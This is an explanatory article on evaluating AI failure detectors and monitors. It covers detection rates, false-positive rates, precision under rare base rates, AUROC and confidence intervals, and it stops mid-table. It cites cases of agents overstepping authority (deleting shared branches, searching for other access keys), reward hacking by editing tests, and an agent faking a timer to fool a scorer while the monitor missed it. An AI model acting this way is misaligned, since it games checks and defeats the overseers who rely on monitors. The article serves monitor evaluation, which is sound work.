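# Detection rates and false-positive counts in small tests of AI failure detectors

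## What a failure detector is and how its results are counted

A failure detector is an automated system that reads the work of an AI system and flags cases where something may have gone wrong. AI companies, outside evaluators and researchers use detectors because AI systems produce far more text and code than people can check. Much of that output comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. The full record of one run is called a transcript, or a "trajectory" in many papers. A detector that watches running agents is usually called a monitor.

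Detectors look for different kinds of failure. Some look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. Others look for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, for lies, or for actions that nobody authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of unauthorised actions from Anthropic's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete the versions on the shared server. In another, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys.

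### How detectors work

The simplest failure detector is a language model that is given the transcript and asked whether anything is wrong with it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely adopted approach. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built its monitors this way for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). It cut each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor could see the task, and asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason.

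Other detectors use activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest, the mass-mean probe. Researchers average the activations from deceptive responses and from honest ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction *w* in the space of activations. For a new response with activations *h*, the detector classes the response as deceptive if *w*ᵀ*h* is above a cutoff. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of six models and used GPT-4o, given only the text, as the baseline.

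Some failure detectors are fixed rules that use no AI. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking on programming problems, one rule checks whether the agent edited the test files. Such a rule can do very well when the failure nearly always takes the same form. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tried a yes-or-no flag for edited tests on runs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The flag ranked cheating runs above clean runs on the same problem about 94% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 89% for a trained text classifier. But 2,506 of the 2,529 cheating runs involved tampering with the tests, so there was little other cheating for the flag to detect.

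One run in METR's collection shows how a detector can miss a failure. The agent was asked to make graphics-processor code run faster. Among its changes, it replaced Python's clock function with a version that returned a thousandth of the true value, so that the scoring program would measure a much shorter running time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0. Its stated reason was that the agent had made valid optimisations without, among other things, "mocking timers".

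### The two-by-two table

The run with the doctored clock is a failure case, which is a test item that contains the failure the detector should catch. A clean case is an item that does not contain it. Detectors sometimes flag clean cases by mistake. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, reports that its rules for spotting cheating also flagged ordinary debugging and agents that had good reason to add new tests.

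Every case in a test has one of four outcomes, and a two-by-two table holds the counts. For example, the makers of an invented Detector A test it on 12 failure cases and 40 clean cases. It catches 11 of the 12 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 40 clean cases.

| Detector A | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cases | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Clean cases | 3 | 37 | 40 |

Detector B, also invented, goes through the same 52 cases. It catches 12 of the 12 and wrongly flags 20 of the 40.

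| Detector B | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cases | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Clean cases | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The usual measures all come from dividing one number in such a table by another. For Detector A they work out like this:

| Measure | What it divides | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged failure cases by all failure cases | 11/12 = 92% |
| False-positive rate | flagged clean cases by all clean cases | 3/40 = 7.5% |
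| Precision | flagged failure cases by all flagged cases | 11/14 = 79% |

The detection rate is also called recall, sensitivity, or the true-positive rate. Some authors report its complement, the share of failures missed, which is 1/12 for Detector A. Yang and colleagues call this the "miss rate", and Anthropic calls it the false-negative rate. The false-positive count is the number of clean cases flagged, here 3, and it is hard to interpret without the total number of clean cases, here 40.

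The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures in the setting where people will use the detector. No test table contains it. Failures make up 12 of the 52 cases here, or 23%, only because the testers chose that mix. METR likewise warns that, because of how it searched for and selected runs, the frequency of labels in its collection does not measure how often models misbehave. Precision also depends on the mix, so the 79% would change in a setting with a different base rate.

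Many detectors produce a score and flag a case when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold can add flags on both failure cases and clean cases, but it never removes any. Each threshold gives its own two-by-two table, and a published table shows the results for just one. METR estimated that its staff could handle flags on about 5% of clean runs, so it reported detection rates at that level. In practice, a scale of 0 to 10 may offer fewer distinct thresholds than it appears to, because METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the two ends.

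### The false-positive rate and the share of alarms that are false

Detector A raised 14 alarms, and 3 of them were false. Its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that were false, is 21%, which equals one minus its precision. Its false-positive rate is 7.5%, because that measure divides the 3 false alarms by the 40 clean cases.

The gap can be much wider. The rules in *FrogNano* flagged 546 of 2,499 transcripts as suspicious, and a language-model judge confirmed 31 of those as real cheating. Precision was therefore 5.7%, and about 94% of the flags were false. If the rules missed no cheating, they wrongly flagged 515 of 2,468 clean runs, a false-positive rate of about 21%. A few dozen missed cheats would barely change that rate. Describing the result as "94% false positives" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the rules flag nearly every clean run.

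Authors as well as readers confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from several safety monitors fell on safe runs, and it calls this share a high false-positive rate. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires the number of safe runs that raised no alarm. For example, 200 false alarms would mean a rate of 2% among 10,000 safe runs and 50% among 400. The same confusion occurs in older work and outside AI. *SNPdetector*, a paper on software for finding genetic variants, reports a "false positive rate" that divides false discoveries by all discoveries, then notes that the formula has another name. In medicine, the review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* gives both formulas and says the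 terms are "not interchangeable". Because the label is unreliable, the safest way to tell which measure a paper reports is to check the denominator.

### What counts as one case

The denominator also depends on what the testers count. Anthropic's monitor judges single actions, such as one command that an agent proposes to run. Several commands joined on one line count as one action, but the same commands on separate lines would count as several. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, counts whole sessions instead. The judge goes by each session's worst point, so one violation is enough to mark a session, further violations don't add to the count, and a later apology or repair doesn't remove the mark.

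The number of failures in a test can vary widely depending on whether actions, runs or incidents are counted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, discovered that agents in a cyber-security test had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. AISI adds that the 19 "were not separate incidents", since most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity. Counting by incident would therefore give only a few failures.

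Suppose a monitor had raised exactly one correct alarm in each of those 10 runs. It would have caught 10 of 10 when counted by run, and 10 of 19, or 53%, when counted by action. Both figures are correct. The count by run is probably more useful if one alarm is enough to make someone stop the run, but the count by action is necessary if the monitor has to block each harmful action separately.

Changing the unit shifts the false-alarm rate in the opposite direction. Anthropic reports that its full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 100 actions would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower the share of sessions affected, but that share would still be far above 0.4%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes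 the same problem in monitors that judged a model's reasoning one step at a time. A flag on any step flagged the whole trace, so the risk of a false alarm grew with length. The weakest monitor there cleared 17.8% of clean traces, and the strongest cleared 96.7%.

Timing can also affect whether a detection counts. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) counts a failed run as caught only if the monitor stops it at or after the first critical error that the agent never corrected. An earlier stop doesn't count, even though the run would have failed. Without this timing rule, the same monitor's detection rate on the same runs would be the same or higher.

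### Why tests are often small

Twelve failure cases leave a wide range of uncertainty, but real failures are hard to collect. The study of coding sessions found severe cases of agents evading oversight in 1.9% of the sessions in its public dataset. At that rate, a tester would have to review about 630 sessions to find 12. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its authority to set against its 10,000 ordinary actions. The company explains that for each such case, its model, Claude, has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt. METR searched its past runs for odd scores and telltale keywords and found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, compared with 1,014 clean runs that people had reviewed.

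Labelling is slow. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that one earlier benchmark, with a main annotator and four rounds of checking, took about 115 person-minutes per transcript, or $38 at $20 an hour. At that rate, labelling the 52 cases in the test of Detectors A and B would take about 100 person-hours and cost about $2,000, and experts tend to charge more than $20 an hour. The paper's estimate for another benchmark is 27.5 minutes per transcript for each annotator. The length of transcripts is a large part of the problem. The 1,794 agent runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain more than 63,000 steps. Its researchers judged fully manual annotation prohibitively expensive, so they had a language model draft the labels and two people check every failed run.

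Those two people agreed closely, though this may be partly because they started from the same draft. Agreement was much worse in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), where 22 graduate students read failed runs and marked the step at which each run first went wrong. Pairs of students picked the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs gave answers more than 20 steps apart. Finding the exact step is harder than saying whether a run contains a failure, so these figures overstate the doubt about a yes-or-no label, but they apply fully to a test that counts by step.

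Clean cases need checking as well. METR's collection includes 8,229 runs that it presumes to be clean but did not review by hand, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be nearly 500 runs, several times the number of confirmed natural reward hacks. If a detector correctly flagged one of them, it would be counted as a false positive, so METR scores its monitors only on the reviewed runs. Some projects save effort by having people review only what a detector has flagged. In the more thorough scheme in *EvilGenie*, a person reviews a run if it is flagged by any one of five language-model judges, a set of held-out tests or the file-edit rule. Failures that all of them miss are never counted.

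Each run costs money, both for the agent to work through a long task and for the monitor to read the result. Yang and colleagues mostly limited their comparison to models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because monitoring at scale is expensive.

Testers who want more failures can create synthetic failure transcripts, which are records constructed to contain a failure. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to smuggle out data, and Yang and colleagues built 1,505 failure cases, each paired with a clean case for the same task. METR also happened to get 1,505 runs, by instructing models to sandbag or do similar things. It cautions that these prompted examples are often obvious and that an agent with something to hide might be much subtler.

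## Why a detection rate alone says little

Detector B has a higher detection rate than Detector A because it caught all 12 failures and A caught 11. A detector that flags every case would also catch all 12 without being taught anything about failures, but it would flag all 40 clean cases too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper on software that watches computers for break-ins, Axelsson jokes that someone who takes everything with a big red nose for a clown will find every clown but also mistake Rudolph the reindeer for one.

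A detector can also reach a high detection rate by guessing. If it flags each case with probability *p*, whatever the case contains, its detection rate and false-positive rate will both equal *p* on average. With *p* at 92%, it would match A's detection rate but flag about 37 of the 40 clean cases. A flagged only 3, which is the evidence that it can tell failures from clean runs.

B also does better than chance, because a random guesser that flagged half of the clean cases would catch only about 6 of the 12 failures. Axelsson suggests checking a new detector against a randomised version of an old one. Suppose A also flagged a random 46% of the cases it now passes. Its false-positive rate would rise to 50%, the same as B's, and its detection rate would rise to about 95.5%. B's lead over this version of A would be about half a failure case out of 12. Keeping only a random 15% of B's flags would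 lower its false-positive rate to A's 7.5%, but its detection rate would fall to 15%.

Some monitors in real research also come close to flagging everything. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to spot sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias in answers to questions. The monitor missed few failures in almost every category of their benchmark, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of the clean cases, depending on the category.

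### Moving the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold can raise its detection rate without improving the detector. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) gives the example of bilirubin, a substance measured in the blood. A lower cutoff catches more patients with liver trouble but also flags more healthy people.

A and B could be the same software at two thresholds. Suppose the one failure that A missed had a low score, and 17 of the clean cases that A did not flag scored at least as high. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that failure would produce B's results, with 12 of 12 failures and 20 of 40 clean cases flagged. The detection rate would rise from 92% to 100%, but the detector would be no better at telling failures from clean cases.

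When the detector is a language model, the wording of the prompt can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on clean cases. Across the 22 models they compared, miss rates and false-alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54, so models that missed fewer violations tended to flag more clean cases. The correlation is only moderate because models also differ in skill. A few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, had fairly low rates of both errors, while many others did worse on both than at least one other model.

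Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent has two stages, which differ mostly in their instructions. The first stage is quick and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It missed 6.6% of the real cases of agents overstepping their authority and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, this time reasoning step by step. Together, the two stages flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions, as mentioned earlier, but missed 17% of the real cases.

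### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how strongly a flag indicates a real failure. A's ratio is 0.917/0.075, or about 12, so A is about 12 times as likely to flag a failure as a clean case. B's ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. Random flagging has a ratio of 1 at any *p*, and so does flagging everything.

Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a failure before the flag gives the odds after it. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a failure, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. A flag from A raises them to about 12 to 999, or roughly 1 to 80. A flag from B raises them to 2 to 999, or about 1 to 500.

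Anthropic's second stage made its monitor worse by detection rate alone, since the share of real cases caught fell from 93.4% to 83%. But the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, rose from about 11 to about 208, so each flag became much stronger evidence of a real case. The ratio doesn't show whether that gain was worth the extra missed cases, because it doesn't measure how many failures get through. A detector that caught 1 failure in 100 and flagged 1 clean run in 20,000 would have a ratio of 200 but miss 99% of failures.

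### Precision when failures are rare

People who review alarms want to know how many of them will be real. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and simple counting is enough to derive it. Let π be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* runs, π*N* contain a failure, and the detector flags *D*π*N* of those. The other (1 − π)*N* runs are clean, and the detector flags *F*(1 − π)*N* of them. Divide the real alarms by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

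precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times and 1 run in 1,000 contains a failure, giving 100 failures and 99,900 clean runs. Detector A catches about 92 of the failures and wrongly flags about 7,490 clean runs, so its precision is about 1.2%. Detector B catches all 100 failures but wrongly flags 49,950 clean runs, so its precision is about 0.2%.

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
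|---|---|---|
| 12 in 52, as in the test | 79% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 58% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

When failures are rare, improving the detection rate barely changes precision. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails. If A caught every failure and still flagged 7.5% of clean runs, its precision would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise its precision to 2.4%. A could flag only about 1 clean run in 1,090 if half of its alarms were to be real.

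Axelsson showed how the base-rate fallacy applies to detecting computer break-ins, starting with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and assume the chance is 99%.

He then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day. It has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to a break-in. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be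 real, even if it caught every break-in. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

When he compared published test results with this standard, several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though the best came close to meeting it. He cautioned that he had assumed the base rate, treated all break-ins as equally hard to spot, and fixed the unit at ten records, although real detectors might need more or fewer. He thought that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could. These reservations affect the figure of 1 in 100,000 but not the formula, which holds for any base rate.

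The same problem appears in recent work on AI agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of the 165 runs in one pooled test were failures, and precision stayed between 97% and 99%. The paper uses Bayes' rule to show that a detector that catches 63.2% of failures and flags 10% of clean runs would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, calculates precision at a stated base rate and reports it alongside the share of missed cases.

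An AI agent is hijacked when it follows instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested detectors themselves, including a simple statistical classifier that caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions were attacked, this classifier would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

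They also found a weakness in calculations like the one for A and B, which put a single false-positive rate into Bayes' rule even though that rate is an average over different kinds of clean case. Their classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are clean runs included in the benchmark to make the task difficult. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The estimate of 7,490 false alarms for A therefore depends on the 40 clean cases resembling the runs that the company will see.

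### What single scores hide

Many papers combine the two kinds of error into one number so that readers can rank detectors. On the 52 test cases, A beats B on every such score in the table, which is the right ranking for most uses. The last two columns show detectors with no skill.

| Score on the 52 test cases | A | B | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 62% | 23% | 77% |
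| Balanced accuracy | 92% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 85% | 55% | 38% | 0% |
| g-mean² | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right. When most cases are not failures, a detector can score well by never flagging anything. Such a detector scores 77% here, higher than B. If only 1 in 1,000 cases were a failure, it would score 99.9%, and A would score 92.5%.

Balanced accuracy removes that reward. It averages the detection rate and the share of clean cases passed, so any detector without skill gets 50%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses it as the main measure for monitors that check reasoning. However, it weights the two rates equally, even when one matters much more than the other. A Detector C that catches half of the failures and never flags a clean case would score 75%, the same as B. Over the company's 100,000 runs, C would raise 50 alarms, all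 of them real, while B would raise 50,050, of which 100 would be real. Balanced accuracy also barely reflects changes in a small false-positive rate. If a detector went from flagging 0.1% of clean runs to flagging 1.1%, its balanced accuracy would drop by half a percentage point, but it would raise eleven times as many false alarms.

An average can also combine different abilities. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gave monitors the correct answer to each physics problem, and their mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. They caught far more errors in solutions with a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they improved on solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The higher score came largely from checking answers, which takes much less skill than checking an argument.

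Several papers on monitors that read a model's written reasoning instead use a score called g-mean². In its simple form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, it is the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean cases passed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor that always flags, or never does, scores 0. This makes g-mean² a useful check on a rising detection rate. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), researchers nudged models towards certain behaviour and asked a monitor whether the reasoning showed the influence. Making the nudge explicit raised the detection rate by 46, 11 and 42 points in three settings, but g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34, so counting false alarms almost eliminated the gain in the second setting. However,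 B and C also tie on g-mean², at 0.5 each.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate. It is twice the number of real alarms, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed failures. Like precision, it changes with the mix of cases. A's F1 of 85% would fall to about 2.4% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. When most cases in a test are failures, a detector can get a high F1 without any skill. Flagging all of the 165 runs mentioned above, of which 144 were failures, would give an F1 of 93%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that F1 on a benchmark gives little information about how a monitor performs in use, since benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

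The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, depends on neither the mix of failures and clean runs nor the threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Here, a case is a failure and a control is a clean run. The AUROC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks runs. But if A and B were one detector at two thresholds, they would have the same AUROC, even though one threshold would produce 7,490 false alarms and the other 49,950.

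The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also covers false-positive rates that nobody would accept. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, although a detector for rare failures may have to work in exactly that range. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) shows a simulation with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision across thresholds of only 0.32. Abbasi and colleagues ran one published monitoring prompt on two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the AUROCs on recorded agent runs were almost identical, at 0.930 and 0.934. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alarm, both versions caught close to 90% of hijacked runs, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of clean runs and the Claude version 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacked, 9.6% of the Llama version's alarms would be correct, compared with 32% of the Claude version's.

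*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate as an alternative to AUC that is popular with anti-virus companies. It is probably the most useful single figure for a monitor, if the fixed level suits the job. METR set its level at 5% based on what its staff could handle. At 5%, the company with 100,000 runs would get about 5,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

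B's table gives no detection rate at a 7.5% false-positive rate, so comparing it directly with A at that rate would require B's scores. Some detectors cannot reach a chosen false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that if some clean runs get the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below the share of clean runs with that score unless the detector flags nothing. A false-positive rate set in the laboratory may also change under other conditions. One neural-network detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 4.5% of clean runs, but it flagged 73.7% at the same threshold when the researchers hid the names of the tools the agents were using.

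### When detection should come first

A serious argument for putting detection above everything else is that a missed failure may be a disaster, such as an agent deleting a production database or publishing a company's source code, while a false alarm may take someone a few minutes to deal with. A detector that flags too much therefore looks like the sensible choice.

Over the 100,000 runs, B catches about 8 more failures than A and raises about 42,460 more false alarms, or roughly 5,100 for each extra failure caught. If checking a false alarm takes five minutes, catching each extra failure takes about 425 hours of work. At $20 an hour, the rate used in one of the earlier labelling estimates, that work costs about $8,500. Many accidents would cost a company more than that, so on these figures it could reasonably choose B.

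This calculation uses both false-positive rates, though, so someone who knew only the detection rates of 92% and 100% could not do it. They also could not distinguish B from a detector that flags everything, which catches just as many failures but takes twice as much checking as B.

The calculation also assumes that there are enough reviewers and that they check the last alarm as carefully as the first. If the 100,000 runs all happened in one day, reviewing B's alarms would take about 520 people working eight hours each, and reviewing A's would take about 79. Axelsson's hypothetical office has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson found no experiments on how such officers cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

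Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running commands, rather like a detector that flags everything and leaves the judgement to a person. Users approve 97% of these requests. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions that each included a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

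Anthropic published this study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated monitor, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, the results suggest that a detector's own detection rate can differ greatly from the combined rate of detector and reviewer. Suppose reviewers recognised 17% of the real failures among A's alarms and 5% of those among B's much longer list. Of the 100 failures, they would stop about 16 with A and 5 with B.

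*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in computer security: acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Detection deserves priority when something other than a tired person handles the false alarms. Anthropic's first stage can flag 8.5% of ordinary actions because the second stage rechecks each flag within the same system. When the full monitor blocks an action by mistake, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm means one retry. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic adds that if every mistaken block ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks. However, a second stage can't catch a failure that the first one let through.

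Medicine is stricter about false positives in first-stage tests. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* says screening tests need a very low false-positive rate, though tests for fatal diseases may allow a slightly higher one if they catch nearly every case. A screening programme tests many healthy people, and each false alarm affects one of them. So whether a first stage should over-flag depends on how many clean cases pass through it and what happens to the ones it flags. Someone with only 52 transcripts to check before a decision could use B and read all 32 that it flags.

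### Low false-positive counts

A false-positive figure is equally uninformative without a detection rate. A detector that never flags anything raises no false alarms, and one that flags a random 1% of cases has a false-positive rate of only 1% but also catches only 1% of failures.

When failures are rare, nearly all the runs a monitor passes are clean, however bad the monitor is. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a failure, a company could correctly report that 99.9% of the runs its monitor passed were clean even if the monitor was switched off. That figure can look even more reassuring than a high detection rate.

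A detector can raise fewer false alarms while getting worse at catching some failures, so its false-positive rate alone can mislead. When Yang and colleagues trained their small model on all of their training data, it raised fewer false alarms overall. But it went from missing 49% of the cases of specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in its task, to missing 70%.

The most extreme example comes from Abbasi and colleagues, who trained a text classifier on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested it on that benchmark and another. On new cases from the first, it caught 76.3% of the attacks and flagged none of 825 clean runs. On the second, it flagged none of 392 clean runs and none of 2,294 hijacked ones.

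## What a few dozen cases can and cannot show

Detector A's detection rate of 92% comes from 12 failure cases, and its false-positive rate of 7.5% comes from 40 clean ones. Testing the same detector on another 52 cases of the same kind would probably produce different figures. An interval around each rate indicates how far chance could have moved it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the American standards body NIST, separates a system's accuracy on the items in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. We know without an interval that A caught 11 of the 12 failures in this test, but the company with 100,000 runs wants to know how A would do on other runs. Estimating that requires wider intervals, because the test could have contained different items. NIST adds that two systems may differ clearly on the items tested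 while the evidence for a difference in the wider population stays weak.

### The binomial model

The usual model treats a test as a series of tosses of a biased coin. A has a true detection rate *p*, which nobody knows. Each failure case gives it the same chance *p* of a catch, and a catch on one case makes a catch on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of catching exactly *k* failures out of *n* is then

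P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If A's true rate were 80%, it would catch at least 11 of 12 failures in about 27% of such tests, so its result is compatible with 80%. If the true rate were 60%, it would do that well in only about 2% of tests. A 95% interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, should be about 95%.

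### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductions to statistics teach the normal interval, also called the Wald interval. With *r* as the observed rate, *k*/*n*, it is

*r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With a dozen cases and a rate close to 100%, the curve is lopsided and the approximation is poor. For A's 11 of 12, the normal interval runs from 76% to 107%. For B's 12 of 12, the part under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that a dozen cases can prove B never misses anything.

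Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They also give a condition for when the interval extends below 0% or above 100%. This happens when a detector catches 10 or 11 of 12 failure cases, or wrongly flags one, two or three of 40 clean cases. A reasonably good detector would often produce such results.

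Capping the interval at 100% does not change its lower end. For A, the lower end is 76%, which is at least 11 percentage points too high according to each of the methods below.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval starts from the same bell curve but measures its width differently. The normal interval works out the spread from the observed rate, which is why the spread vanishes at 12 of 12. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate *p*, works out the spread that *p* itself would produce, and keeps *p* if the observed rate lies within *z* standard deviations of it. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. At the two ends of the interval, the distance is exactly *z* standard deviations:

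(*r* − *p*)² = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation in *p*:

(*n* + *z*²)*p*² − (2*nr* + *z*²)*p* + *nr*² = 0

Its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

*p* = [*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For A's detection rate, *r* is 0.917 and *n* is 12. The centre of the interval is 81.56% and the half-width is 16.95 points, so the interval runs from 64.6% to 98.5%. The centre is below the observed 92% because the formula shifts it towards 50% when the sample is small. With thousands of cases, the shift would be negligible.

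The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly, with no bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is 61.5%, the rate at which a detector would catch 11 or more of 12 in only 2.5% of tests. Its upper end is 99.8%, the rate at which a detector would catch 11 or fewer in only 2.5% of tests. The method is guaranteed to produce an interval containing the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

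A Bayesian interval begins with a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. The common choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *k* catches in *n* cases, Bayes' rule turns this uniform prior into a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. For A these are 12 and 2, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 64.0% to 98.1%. Someone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in that range. A Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval shouldn't be read this way, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people often do so. Its 95% describes how often, over many tests, the method gives an interval that contains the true rate.

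| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12 | 76.0% to 107.3% | 64.6% to 98.5% | 61.5% to 99.8% | 64.0% to 98.1% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 75.8% to 100% | 73.5% to 100% | 75.3% to 99.8% |
| 3 of 40 | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 2.7% to 19.9% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

The last three columns differ by a few points at most. For a test of this size, choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

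### The range of false alarms

The earlier projection for 100,000 runs used A's observed false-positive rate of 7.5% and gave about 7,490 false alarms. The Wilson interval for 3 of 40 is 2.6% to 19.9%, and the projection varies widely across that range. The table below keeps A's detection rate at 92%, the base rate at 1 in 1,000 and the checking time at five minutes per alarm.

| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Reviewers needed if all runs fall on one day |
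|---|---|---|---|
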